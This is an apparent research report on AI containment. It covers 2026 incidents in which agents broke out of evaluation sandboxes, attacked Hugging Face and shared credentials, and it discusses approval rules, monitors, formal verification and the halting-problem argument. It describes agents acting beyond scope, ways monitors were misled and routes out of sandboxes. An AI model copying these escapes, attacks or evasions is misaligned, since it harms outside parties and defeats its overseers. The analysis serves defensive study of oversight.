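The maintainer had an advantage over the gatekeepers in the AI box tests because the maintainer could decide by inspecting the proposed code instead of relying on what anyone said about it.

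Gatekeepers might also ask the system what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues tested how reliable such answers are by recreating the incident in a simulation. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits.

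Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The gap between what they said and what they did depended partly on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Still, an operator who grants access because an agent gives sensible answers about harm is relying on weak evidence.

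### Defences and their costs

One defence is to require at least two people to approve opening the sandbox. As with layers of isolation, a second person adds little if both people read the same message or one usually defers to the other. Requiring a second person also causes delay, because that person has to be available and understand the request.

A developer can also give the authority to loosen the system's limits only to people who don't talk with it. They see the request and the evidence but not the system's argument. The drawbacks are that the person who knows the work best no longer decides, and that the system may have a good reason that others need to hear. For example, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that repeatedly tried to give up its task was right that it could not finish.

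Limiting the system's output gives it less to persuade with. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an oracle that answers only yes or no, which conveys a single bit. A choice among 1,000 prepared answers conveys about ten bits, while a page of ordinary English carries a few thousand. People can also examine every prepared answer in advance. Bostrom suggests asking several slightly different oracles and showing their answers only if they all agree, though similar oracles might share the same flaw. But an oracle this restricted cannot write a program or explain its reasoning, and a false "yes" can still do a lot of damage.

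Operators can also decide in advance what would justify more access and refuse everything else, however good the argument sounds, so that they don't need to win a debate with the system. Software or other people have to enforce the rule, because an operator's own resolve isn't enough. The gatekeepers who lost to Yudkowsky had presumably resolved to refuse too. A fixed rule will also block some justified exceptions.

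A second model that advises the operator costs less, but it makes people too cautious. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, participants made the appropriate decision about honest assistants 8.6 percentage points less often when the adviser was present. In the file-access decision, the harm was smaller than this figure suggests, because participants usually offered narrower access instead of refusing outright. In simulated conversations, even advisers much weaker than the manipulative model reduced its success by an average of 21.2 points. A more capable system might learn to mislead the adviser as well.

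A common objection is that these defences make the system less useful, and that people tend to switch off safeguards that get in their way. This is largely true of restricting the system to narrow outputs. A coding agent that could only say yes or no would be worthless, so that defence suits questions with short answers. The other defences apply only to decisions about giving the system more access, and an agent can write thousands of lines of code without anyone making such a decision. A team that makes two of these decisions a week can accept a day's delay for each. If it makes fifty a day, people will soon approve them without reading, so the sandbox has to include the access most tasks need from the start.

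These defences do not cover the work the AI produces, which somebody will often run outside the sandbox. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI's player could not win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a harmful gift, but a real system has no such restriction. Careful review reduces this danger but takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

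## How can safeguards be made hard to disable and systems easy to stop?

Requiring a second person to approve more access for an AI system protects against a persuasive system, and also against a tired operator, a team in a hurry, or an engineer who forgets to undo a change. It works best as part of a wider rule that lets one person stop a run but requires at least two to loosen its limits.

The rule treats the two decisions differently because getting them wrong has different consequences. Stopping a harmless evaluation wastes computing time and may delay a release, while wrongly connecting an evaluation to the internet may harm strangers, often in ways nobody can undo.

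Some factory machines already let workers keep them stopped. Before entering the danger area, a worker takes a key out of a lock, and the machine cannot start until the key is back. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), or ISO 14119, calls this key a personnel key. It is the international standard on interlocks, the devices that keep a machine from running while its guard is open. While the worker holds the key, a supervisor in a hurry cannot restart the machine alone.

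Suppose any one of ten people can open a sandbox alone, and each has an independent 1% chance of ever giving in. The chance that someone opens it is nearly 10%, but this falls to about 0.4% if two have to agree. Now suppose each of the ten has a 20% chance of noticing that a run has gone wrong. The chance that the run is stopped is 89% if one person can stop it alone, but 62% if two have to notice.

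Letting each person on a team stop a run leads to more needless stops. If each person on a team of ten has a 1% chance per week of stopping a harmless run, the team loses about five runs a year.

### Loosening a limit

A second approver helps most when that person does not need the result. A colleague on the same project has the same deadline and will tend to agree, but an outsider takes longer to brief. Neither OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident nor Anthropic's account of its changes mentions a two-person rule or an expiry date for exceptions, though both companies may have such rules internally.

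If an exception expires automatically, nobody has to remember to remove it. The average number of open exceptions is the rate at which a team grants them multiplied by how long each one lasts. A team that grants two a week and never removes any has 104 open after a year. If each lasts a day, the average is about 0.3. Anthropic's setting that switched off both its biology classifiers and their log lasted about eleven months. With a monthly expiry, someone would have had to renew it about ten times, and could have noticed the missing log each time. But an exception can expire in the middle of a long run, and people may respond to expiry dates by asking for more time than they need.

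The power to grant exceptions can be temporary too. Standing access is permission that an account holds all the time. In the spring, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data. The reduction included automated accounts, which matter because an agent that takes over a service can do whatever the service can do. Without standing access, an engineer has to request administrator rights for each job, which is inconvenient during routine work and can cause serious delays in the middle of the night.

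Operators can also separate control of the network from control of the workload. OpenAI's new design is meant to stop sandboxes from changing their own network limits, and the same principle can apply to staff. If researchers can start evaluations but cannot edit the firewall, an agent that steals a researcher's password cannot use it to open a new route out. But two teams must then coordinate, and each may assume that the other has checked the settings, as may have happened between Anthropic and Irregular.

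Operators can test safeguards before each run instead of assuming they work. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so a check from last month is weak evidence that the safeguards work today. Testers also need to check each layer separately, because a working layer can hide a broken one. ISO 14119 has an annex on a similar problem in machines, where wiring several interlocks in series can mask a fault in one of them. Testing takes time and covers only the escape routes that somebody thought to try.

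A system that fails closed does not start the run if the test fails or cannot finish, and it stops the run if the monitor breaks. Every fault in a safeguard then causes an outage, and a team that loses a day's work to a broken monitor will want to bypass it next time. Operators who choose to fail closed therefore have to spend money on making the safeguards reliable.

Logging is the easiest measure. A useful entry records who loosened the limit, why, and when the exception ends. The log helps only if somebody reads it, which is easier when exceptions expire and the list of open ones stays short.

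### OpenAI's deadlines

Stopping a run quickly requires someone to know about the problem and have permission to act. OpenAI's reasoning monitors are connected to a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the discovery of concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment themselves, and OpenAI expects a pause unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

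This reverses the burden of proof. Under the new rule, the staff who let the evaluation continue on June 27 would have had to show that nothing was wrong, and they couldn't have. But OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as applying to its reasoning monitors, and the June alert came from a network tool. OpenAI is still writing the list of behaviours that staff must escalate. The list will cover security signals as well, and it includes unauthorised coordination between agents.

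If staff use all the time allowed, an hour passes between detection and the pause, which is fast enough to interrupt an attack that lasts for days but too slow to prevent a single theft. On July 11, OpenAI's agents first got Hugging Face's production systems to reveal internal settings at 04:38, and by 05:04 they had posted working credentials on their message board. Only a live monitor that blocks individual actions could have intervened in those 26 minutes. A pause within the hour could still have helped a great deal, because the agents did not run their first command on a production machine until 16:07.

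The published deadlines also depend on someone answering a page. OpenAI is working on a system that will end an evaluation automatically if the people paged do not respond within "a short period of time", which it does not specify. Until that system works, an unanswered page leaves the agents running. Once it does, a missed page may end a harmless evaluation, but this is a small loss because staff can run it again.

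Ending a model's run is only part of stopping it. Agents at OpenAI, for example, regained control of the package service with a key left over from an earlier run. Responders also have to revoke credentials, cut network connections and look for anything the agents left running, without destroying the evidence. When UK AISI ended its runs in July, it also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

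Restarting a stopped system lifts a restriction, so it needs the same approval as any other exception. When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, the rebuilt package service could still reach the internet. A second approver from outside the evaluation team might have asked about that before the restart. OpenAI now says it will define who can approve restoring a system after an incident.

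### A brake outside the model

A stop control is reliable only if the agent cannot interfere with it. Microsoft has made two proposals, one for how models behave and the other for the systems around them.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft from September, bars Microsoft's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is 37 pages long and is intended to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

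A model that accepts shutdown is easier to stop, and one that reports its reasoning honestly is easier to monitor. But written rules change a model's behaviour only if training makes the model follow them. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions about which flaw to use in ExploitGym, and they still attacked Hugging Face. Operators need a way to stop a model even if it has learned the rules badly.

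In October, Microsoft's chief executive argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that companies should treat AI models like employees with access to important systems. A model doesn't have to be malicious to pose a risk, because any capable actor with such access can make a mistake or come under someone else's control. Companies already manage this risk with employees by giving each person an identity, limiting what that person can do and keeping records.

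Nadella applies the 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. The controls therefore sit outside the model, and an authorised person can always pause or shut it down mid-task. Companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and no model should verify its own work.

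Nadella's essay covers how to stop a system better than how to loosen its restrictions. He wants each organisation to decide independently what a model can access, but doesn't discuss how many people should approve a change or how long it should last. The comparison with employees is also limited, because an employee works at human speed and may fear losing a job, whereas about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared what they found on one message board. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells companies software for managing identities and access.

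OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI models to watch other models, and Nadella's warning about "nested black boxes" applies to these new monitors. He supports such checks but thinks a company relying on them alone may end up with one system it doesn't understand watching another. Anthropic's tests support the concern, since the Mythos 5 agent's mistaken reasoning misled the offline monitor. An alarm on unexpected network connections is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on either model's reasoning.

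### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

Anthropic's incidents happened in another company's environment, where Anthropic's controls did not apply. It has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows internally.

By default, evaluations run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester consider whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds, so whoever wants the connection has to justify it.

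In the supervised escape test before the evaluation, the model first analyses the sandbox's configuration and then tries to get out. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The sandbox stays offline throughout.

Anthropic recommends testing at length whether a model can escape, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. If 100 independent escape attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ordinary runs should be less dangerous than deliberate attempts, but there are many more of them. The test also assumes that the model tries its best to escape, so a sandbox could pass because the model had a reason to keep an escape route secret.

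Testers also have to confirm that each task is solvable in principle. Every prompt has to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use in instructions such as "You should not access the internet".

A stated scope also makes monitoring easier. Anthropic asks testers to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run, using a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise. The monitor can then check whether a target is in scope instead of judging whether an attack looks suspicious, which is nearly impossible in a hacking test. If the run goes outside the scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

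These conditions are sensible, and most respond directly to something that went wrong. However, Anthropic doesn't say how it will check that testers comply, and relying on a supplier's word was part of the original problem. The conditions also didn't cover some other partners who use Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. Anthropic was still writing similar practices for them when it published the conditions.

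Anthropic is building controls into its internal inference, the computing that produces a model's output, to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with protections weaker than the company's new ones. Inference is a good place for these controls because every agent has to use it, whichever tool an employee starts it from. A control there could also block agents that run without logging, which might have stopped the unlogged agents that deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic hasn't published details, and a control against accidents may not stop an employee who deliberately goes around it.

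### One request for internet access

Suppose a researcher wants to give an agent internet access for a single hacking evaluation. The procedure below combines the measures above, though no developer has published all of it.

A request for internet access has to name the model, the sites the agent needs, the reason and the end date. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in its hacking evaluations. If a researcher says the agent needs to download some tools, a reviewer would ask whether stored copies would do, and might find that all but one can come from a local store. For the last one, the proxy could allow downloads from a single site and block uploads.

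This step would probably have prevented most of the harm in UK AISI's own incident. Even if the institute had allowed downloads from GitHub, a proxy that refused uploads would have kept the agent from proposing malicious code there or leaving messages for other agents.

The request also lists every other safeguard that is off, so reviewers can judge the combination. Two people then have to approve it, one who understands the evaluation and one from outside the team whose job is to consider people the agent might harm.

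Somebody also checks the task itself. Such a check might have caught the faulty instructions that made some of UK AISI's runs seem impossible. Anthropic might have noticed that the research model's target would shut down after 24 hours while the run continued. But these checks can fail, as when Irregular looked for real companies with the name it had invented and missed one.

After approval, a network engineer opens the connection for this evaluation only, and the agent gets its own credential. Neither the researcher nor the agent can widen the access.

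An automatic test then tries the approved site, several forbidden ones and every service the sandbox can contact. The run starts only if all the results are correct. With this test, Anthropic would probably have caught the direct connection that Claude Opus 4.7 used. The same kind of test might have caught the problems that OpenAI and Meta had at Irregular, and the open connection that Kimi K3 used at Frontier Security. Nobody had asked for internet access in those cases, so there would have been no request to review. The test therefore has to run before offline evaluations too.

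A simple connection test would have missed the indirect routes in Anthropic's other three incidents and the flaws in OpenAI's package service, which required an exploit to use. A supervised escape attempt would have been more likely to find them, since OpenAI's agents found a new way out less than two days after the service was rebuilt.

During the run, the monitor compares each action with the approved scope. At UK AISI, it could have ended the main run at the agent's first attempt to involve an outsider, instead of after three days. At OpenAI, the alert on June 27 would have led to a pause unless staff could show it was false. A monitor could also end a run when the model repeatedly tries to give up, as the early Claude Opus 4.6 did.

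The connection closes when the run finishes or the approval expires, whichever comes first, and another test confirms that it has closed. To test a newer model the following month, the researcher has to start the process again. UK AISI had relied on a judgement about earlier models, which an expiry date would have forced it to reconsider.

### Removing the reason to go around the rules

A procedure this strict may lead people to work around it. A researcher who needs one file on a Friday evening might use a personal laptop or borrow a colleague's account. That could be less safe than a looser rule, because the people monitoring the official environment wouldn't see what the researcher did.

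Punishment does not reliably stop people from disabling safeguards. SHP Online, a British workplace safety publication, reports that the country's safety regulator found workers defeating interlocks across small and medium-sized engineering firms. Anecdotal evidence suggested that some continued despite enforcement, and the practice often recurred within the same organisation.

ISO 14119 is meant to make interlocks harder to defeat and to reduce the reasons for defeating them. Its definition of defeat covers bypassing an interlock by hand or with everyday objects, including coins, tape, wire, and spare or master keys that nobody controls. In software, a shared administrator password is a close equivalent of such a key.

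Designers can make an interlock physically hard to bypass. Some interlocks open only to a matching coded part, and ISO gives its highest rating only to those with more than 1,000 possible codes, so that a worker cannot easily use a part from another machine. But a worker who has no other way to do the job will still look for a way around it.

ISO (2021), a draft of the standard, has a clause titled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat interlocking devices". The previous edition describes a four-step process for this, beginning with basic requirements for design and installation, according to *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a summary by Fortress Safety, which sells interlocks. An earlier amendment, ISO (2007), suggests giving the machine alternative modes of operation. For example, a slow mode for setting up might let people see what the tool is doing without disabling the guard.

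Developers can apply the same idea to AI agents. If researchers keep asking for the same package, adding it to the local store means they no longer have to ask. A team that often tests models without classifiers could have a ready-made environment with the classifiers off and the network still sealed. The number of exceptions people request is then a useful measure of how well the normal environment suits their work.

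The 2007 amendment also ties the strength of the measures to the risk and to how likely someone is to try to defeat the device. A spreadsheet task in a sandbox with no credentials doesn't need two approvals for a larger memory limit. People will find it easier to take the full procedure seriously if it applies only to network access, classifiers and credentials.

Requiring a second approver is harder to defend in emergencies, when responders may need more access immediately and the approver may be asleep. Hugging Face's investigators met a similar obstacle when commercial models refused to analyse the attack they were investigating.

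Operators can prepare emergency access for people while keeping the agents' limits in place. A single responder can open it, but doing so alerts others immediately, the access expires within hours, and someone reviews its use the next day. An attacker who stole the responder's credentials could misuse this access, so it should allow reading logs and shutting systems down before it allows anything else. If responders also need a model without safeguards, they can run one on machines they control, as Hugging Face did.

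Stopping an agent can be dangerous once people depend on its work. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave some of them in neither system. ISO 14119 defines a stop as a command that brings the machine to a safe state, and some guards stay locked until the danger has passed. For an agent, a safe state might mean finishing or reversing the current change and handing the work to a person. The operator has to build and test that handover before relying on the agent, or the person responsible for stopping it will have good reason to hesitate.

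## Could a system far more capable than its keepers be contained at all?

Investigators worked out what the agents of 2026 had done, although it took them weeks. A system far more capable than its keepers might find ways out that they would not recognise even in a complete record. Superintelligence usually means a system that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. One group of computer scientists has argued that nobody could fully contain such a system, because of a limit on what any computer can calculate. Their theorem is correct, but it concerns perfect prediction of what a system will do, and a boundary can work without predicting anything. The harder problem is getting useful work out of a system whose results its keepers cannot check.

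### The halting argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, treat a superintelligent machine as a program, *R*, that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to the result. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that running *R* on *D* will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm-checker, a procedure that, for any program and input, finishes and correctly determines whether the program will harm humans.

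A perfect harm-checker would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this for every program and input. The argument has five steps:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a second program that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* ever stops, goes on to do something harmful.
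3. *T* only calculates and has no contact with the outside world, so it harms nobody. The second program therefore causes harm if *T* stops, and none if *T* runs forever.
4. Run the harm-checker on the second program. If the answer is "harmful", *T* stops. If the answer is "harmless", *T* runs forever.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved impossible. A perfect harm-checker therefore cannot exist.

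To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide correctly in every case whether to let it act. People face the same limit when checking ordinary source code, and use approximate methods instead. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that keepers could at best make the error rate as small as they liked, but never zero.

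That conclusion is much weaker than the title. In an earlier draft, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called containment itself impossible in principle, but in the published abstract they make this claim only about "total" containment. The Max Planck Society, the research organisation behind one of the institutes involved, was less careful when it announced the result under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

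### What the theorem leaves open

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge object in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem covers all possible programs, while engineers need to understand particular ones. Anyone can predict what a program will do if it just prints one sentence and stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. They add that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs.

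The first point is right, so it does not follow that safety is impossible in principle. The second is less useful for today's agents, because a coding agent's job is to write and run programs. Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work within the narrow limits that make programs easy to verify. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice.

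The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so with a fixed input it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and a checker could in principle find out which. But a kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states, so checking them all is infeasible and the objection that real memory is finite has little practical value.

A more useful reply is that a keeper can refuse any program that nobody has shown to be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition requires the control strategy to let every harmless program act. Without that requirement, it is easy to design a checker that never approves a harmful program. In the example above, the checker could spend up to a million steps searching for a proof that *T* runs forever, and approve the second program only if it found one. It would refuse many harmless programs but approve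 no harmful ones. The theorem shows only that no checker can approve every harmless program and refuse every harmful one.

This reply has a practical weakness, because "shown to be safe" requires a precise definition of harm. Nobody has an exact definition of "never harms humans", as programmers do for a rule like "never writes to this file".

Isolation avoids this difficulty because it limits what a program can reach, whatever the program is trying to do. A computer without a network connection cannot send an email, whether or not anyone could have predicted that it would try. The proof depends on isolation at step 3, where *T* is harmless because it has no contact with the outside world. Alfonseca and colleagues begin their formal argument by supposing that people can contain a superintelligence perfectly while experts test it. They then ask whether the experts could be sure of deciding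 correctly when to let it out. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom they quote, thinks people should never let it out, "regardless of circumstances".

The theorem is therefore mainly about deciding what may leave the box, and it doesn't show that the walls must fail.

### What a container would have to do

Yampolskiy also co-wrote the most detailed early list of requirements for containment. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers how to test an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above human level) before anyone knows its abilities or goals. It points out that the tests needed to show whether testing is safe may themselves be dangerous.

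Their main example is a system trained to get a high score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score directly. A capable system might find the same bugs, then look for more in the software running the game, and end up in control of a server. It would break through each boundary only because doing so raised its score, not because it wanted to be free or had any interest in people. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to try to pass an evaluation.

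Babcock and colleagues set six requirements for a container:

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| No unintended inputs or outputs | No internet access, radio signals, or data left over from earlier tests |
| Trustworthy records | Logs and debugging tools report what the system really computed, and the system cannot edit them |
| Reliable checks | Tripwires shut the system down, and it can neither remove them nor inspect them closely |
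| Reproducibility | Testers can repeat a run with the same inputs and get the same result |
| Secure reset | The hardware returns to a clean state after each test |
| Separate tests | Experiments running at the same time cannot exchange information |

An air gap, which disconnects a computer from every network, helps with the first requirement but does not protect the records or the hardware. Staff may also reconnect the machine to get around a technical problem. Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements, though they thought developers could build it mostly from existing techniques. They proposed several layers, so that a system could attack an outer layer only after breaking an inner one. Detectors in the outer layers would then warn people before the system had broken through all of them.

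The incidents of 2026 support these requirements. OpenAI's research environment did not meet the first or the last, since agents in separate runs left each other notes. Reproducibility has become harder because an agent that uses live websites or other people's servers may never receive the same inputs twice. Babcock and colleagues also warned that virtual machines handled GPUs badly, and METR's hardened sandboxes still cannot use them.

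### Tightness and usefulness

The six requirements describe a box for testing. A developer that has spent billions on a system will also want to use it, and every use requires some way for the system to affect the world. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a superintelligence sealed in a cage that blocks all signals, which would be safe but useless.

Babcock and colleagues grade containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the system or the people working on it. Heavy containment severely limits what they can do, for example by allowing the system to answer only a few multiple-choice questions. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues thought light containment was enough for the research of the time and that developers were unlikely to adopt anything stricter. They expected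 it to be inadequate for a system that had shown it could improve itself.

Tighter containment also cannot solve the problem of checking the system's work. Suppose a superintelligence designs a drug. Its keepers asked for the design, so no boundary will stop it, and they have to decide whether to make the drug. If they understand the design well enough to be sure it is safe, they might not have needed such a capable system. Otherwise, using the drug means trusting the system. The design could also carry a covert message or an attempt to persuade them.

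For some work this conflict is much milder, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. If a system writes a million-line proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step without relying on the system. People only have to make sure that the theorem states what they wanted to know. Software can come close if the system supplies a proof with each program, although the proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify. Drugs and economic policies have no comparable check, because the evidence comes from trying them.

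### Proving that a boundary holds

The same method can check the boundary itself, which matters because ordinary boundaries are already inadequate. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that current models can reliably break out of weakly configured containers. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a restricted environment when told to try.

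Testing a kernel or hypervisor covers only the situations that testers try, whereas formal verification proves that the software meets a precise specification in every situation within a mathematical model of the system. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to a few essential functions). According to the seL4 project, its proofs rule out whole classes of programming error, including some of the memory errors that attackers most often exploit. Some of the proofs apply only to certain types of processor or certain configurations.

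seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the project assumes without proof, including the correctness of about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor and about 1,200 lines that start the system up. The proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets stay secret does not apply to covert timing channels, which a superintelligence might be very good at using.

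Verification has recently reached large commercial systems. Amazon announced a verified component of its cloud hypervisor in 2025, and Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports that it now runs on all of the company's servers that use its Graviton5 processor. The rest of the hypervisor can reach customers' data only through this component, so Amazon can concentrate its proofs on a small amount of code. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes about 330,000 lines of models and proofs. They establish, among other things, that one virtual machine cannot read or change another's private data through the operations covered, which include creating, running and shutting down a virtual machine. The proofs do not yet cover managing some attached devices, and they assume that the compiler and hardware are correct.

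*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves its results about the compiled machine code of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, running on a detailed model of a processor, so the proof doesn't assume that the compiler is correct. AI agents wrote most of the proof under close direction. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel.

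Their theorem shows that xv6's sandbox can isolate a program without anyone predicting what the program will do. A user can run any program in the sandbox, even one that nobody has examined. The program may display anything on the screen, but it cannot corrupt the kernel, and it can change only files that it already has permission to use. The proof does not require solving the halting problem, because it is about the kernel and holds for any program the kernel runs.

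The theorem does not rule out one program leaking information to another, nor does it guarantee that the system will keep working. The proof takes about 1.6 million lines to cover 6,657 lines of kernel code, a ratio of roughly 240 to one, and a kernel such as Linux has tens of millions of lines. AI agents may soon make proofs of that size practical. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found a bug in the official model of the processor, which their proof had to assume was correct. If they had missed it, the proof could have been free of errors and still described a slightly different machine from the one people use.

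*Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) considers what it would take to prove that a hypervisor securely contains untrusted AI. For a hypervisor written in a modern programming language, engineers would need precise, well-tested descriptions of the language, the compiler's internal code, the processor, and the way programs are loaded into memory. They would then have to connect these in one proof, which is still a subject of research. Meanwhile, developers are using mechanisms known to have security flaws to contain systems trained to find such flaws. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided several of the proof steps by working directly on machine code, so progress may be faster than this suggests, at least for small systems.

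A verified kernel would not have prevented most of the 2026 failures, because it would have correctly carried the agents' traffic over an open internet connection or to OpenAI's package service. A proof could rule out those failures only if its specification included the whole network and everything attached to it.

### When an assumption fails

Assumptions can also fail after everyone has relied on them for years. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the new US post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. They are withholding their methods and plan to finish moving their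 own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

Sandboxes depend on cryptography in several places. Digital signatures show where a package came from, encryption protects passwords on their way to a server, and a proxy may rely on certificates to confirm which site it has reached. If one widely used cryptographic method failed, these protections could all fail together in every sandbox that used it, even with no fault in the software. Extra layers do little to prevent this kind of common-cause failure.

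Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which methods are affected, and they do not say that anyone has used the weaknesses to get past a boundary. The announcement still matters for containment, because work with AI models exposed flaws in mathematics that people had trusted to protect them. Even if a keeper lists every assumption behind a boundary, a more capable system may be able to show that some of them are false. The best protection is to rely on fewer assumptions. For example, a machine with no network connection does not need strong encryption to stay offline.

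### What imperfect containment is good for

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, divides ways of controlling such a system into limiting what it can do and shaping what it wants. Containment is in the first group, which he regards as a temporary supplement to the second, because people will eventually have to rely on a superintelligence's aims unless they mean to keep it locked up forever. The drug example supports him, since anyone who uses the design is already relying on the system's aims to some extent.

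This is a strong argument against relying on containment permanently, but it gives little reason not to use it now. Nobody can yet confirm what a model's aims are, so developers need something that limits the damage if they have got the aims wrong. Babcock and colleagues argue that even imperfect containment would reduce the risk, provided it is cheap enough for competitive projects to use. A looser box can prevent more harmful escapes overall than a strict one if more developers adopt it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a very strict box prevents 99% of harmful escapes but only one developer in ten adopts it, while a looser box prevents 70% and eight in ten adopt it. If the developers are otherwise alike, the strict box prevents about 10% of all harmful escapes and the looser one prevents 56%.

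Containment also gives people time to respond. If a system has to defeat several layers, and an alarm goes off at the first, people may be able to shut it down before it gets through the last. How much time they have depends on how fast the system works compared with them, and a superintelligence might get through every remaining layer before anyone read the alert. An automatic shutdown would help, as long as the system had not already found a way to disable it.

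The other benefit is evidence, because a container with reliable records lets researchers study a system's behaviour before they trust it with anything important. They would learn a great deal from an escape attempt, but they learn less from the absence of one as systems become more capable. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a system has aims that would lead it to escape. If a system with such aims would make a visible attempt 80% of the time, a test with no visible attempt lowers their estimate to about 2%. If the system is good enough at waiting or hiding that they would notice an attempt only 10% of the time, the same result lowers their estimate only to about 9%.

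Tests in a container are therefore most informative about systems that are not yet much better than their keepers at deception. Babcock and colleagues wanted researchers to build and test containers early so that they could find the mistakes before the first serious use.

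## Who outside the developer can check or require containment?

In 2026, outsiders learned about most containment failures only because a developer disclosed them. Hugging Face detected the break-in to its systems but could not tell whose agents were responsible. Developers also operate their own systems and can loosen the safeguards, and they invited the outside investigators who examined the incidents. In August, the European Commission gained the power to demand information, but lawyers disagree about whether that power covers a test of an unreleased model.

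### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI planned two days for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues arrived on the evening of July 29. After they pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total.

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and it agreed with the investigators on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. The period also excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could confirm much of what the agents did, but nobody outside OpenAI appears to have verified its account of what its staff knew and decided.

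The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by looking for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 more from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check whether much was missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good test of completeness, although the messages also came from OpenAI.

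They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said the model was unavailable even to its own researchers. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part, for much of the analysis. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of the research model's training. The investigators were free to describe the terms they worked under and to say whether important information was missing.

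METR took no payment, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's need for future invitations is probably a bigger source of bias. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage developers from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

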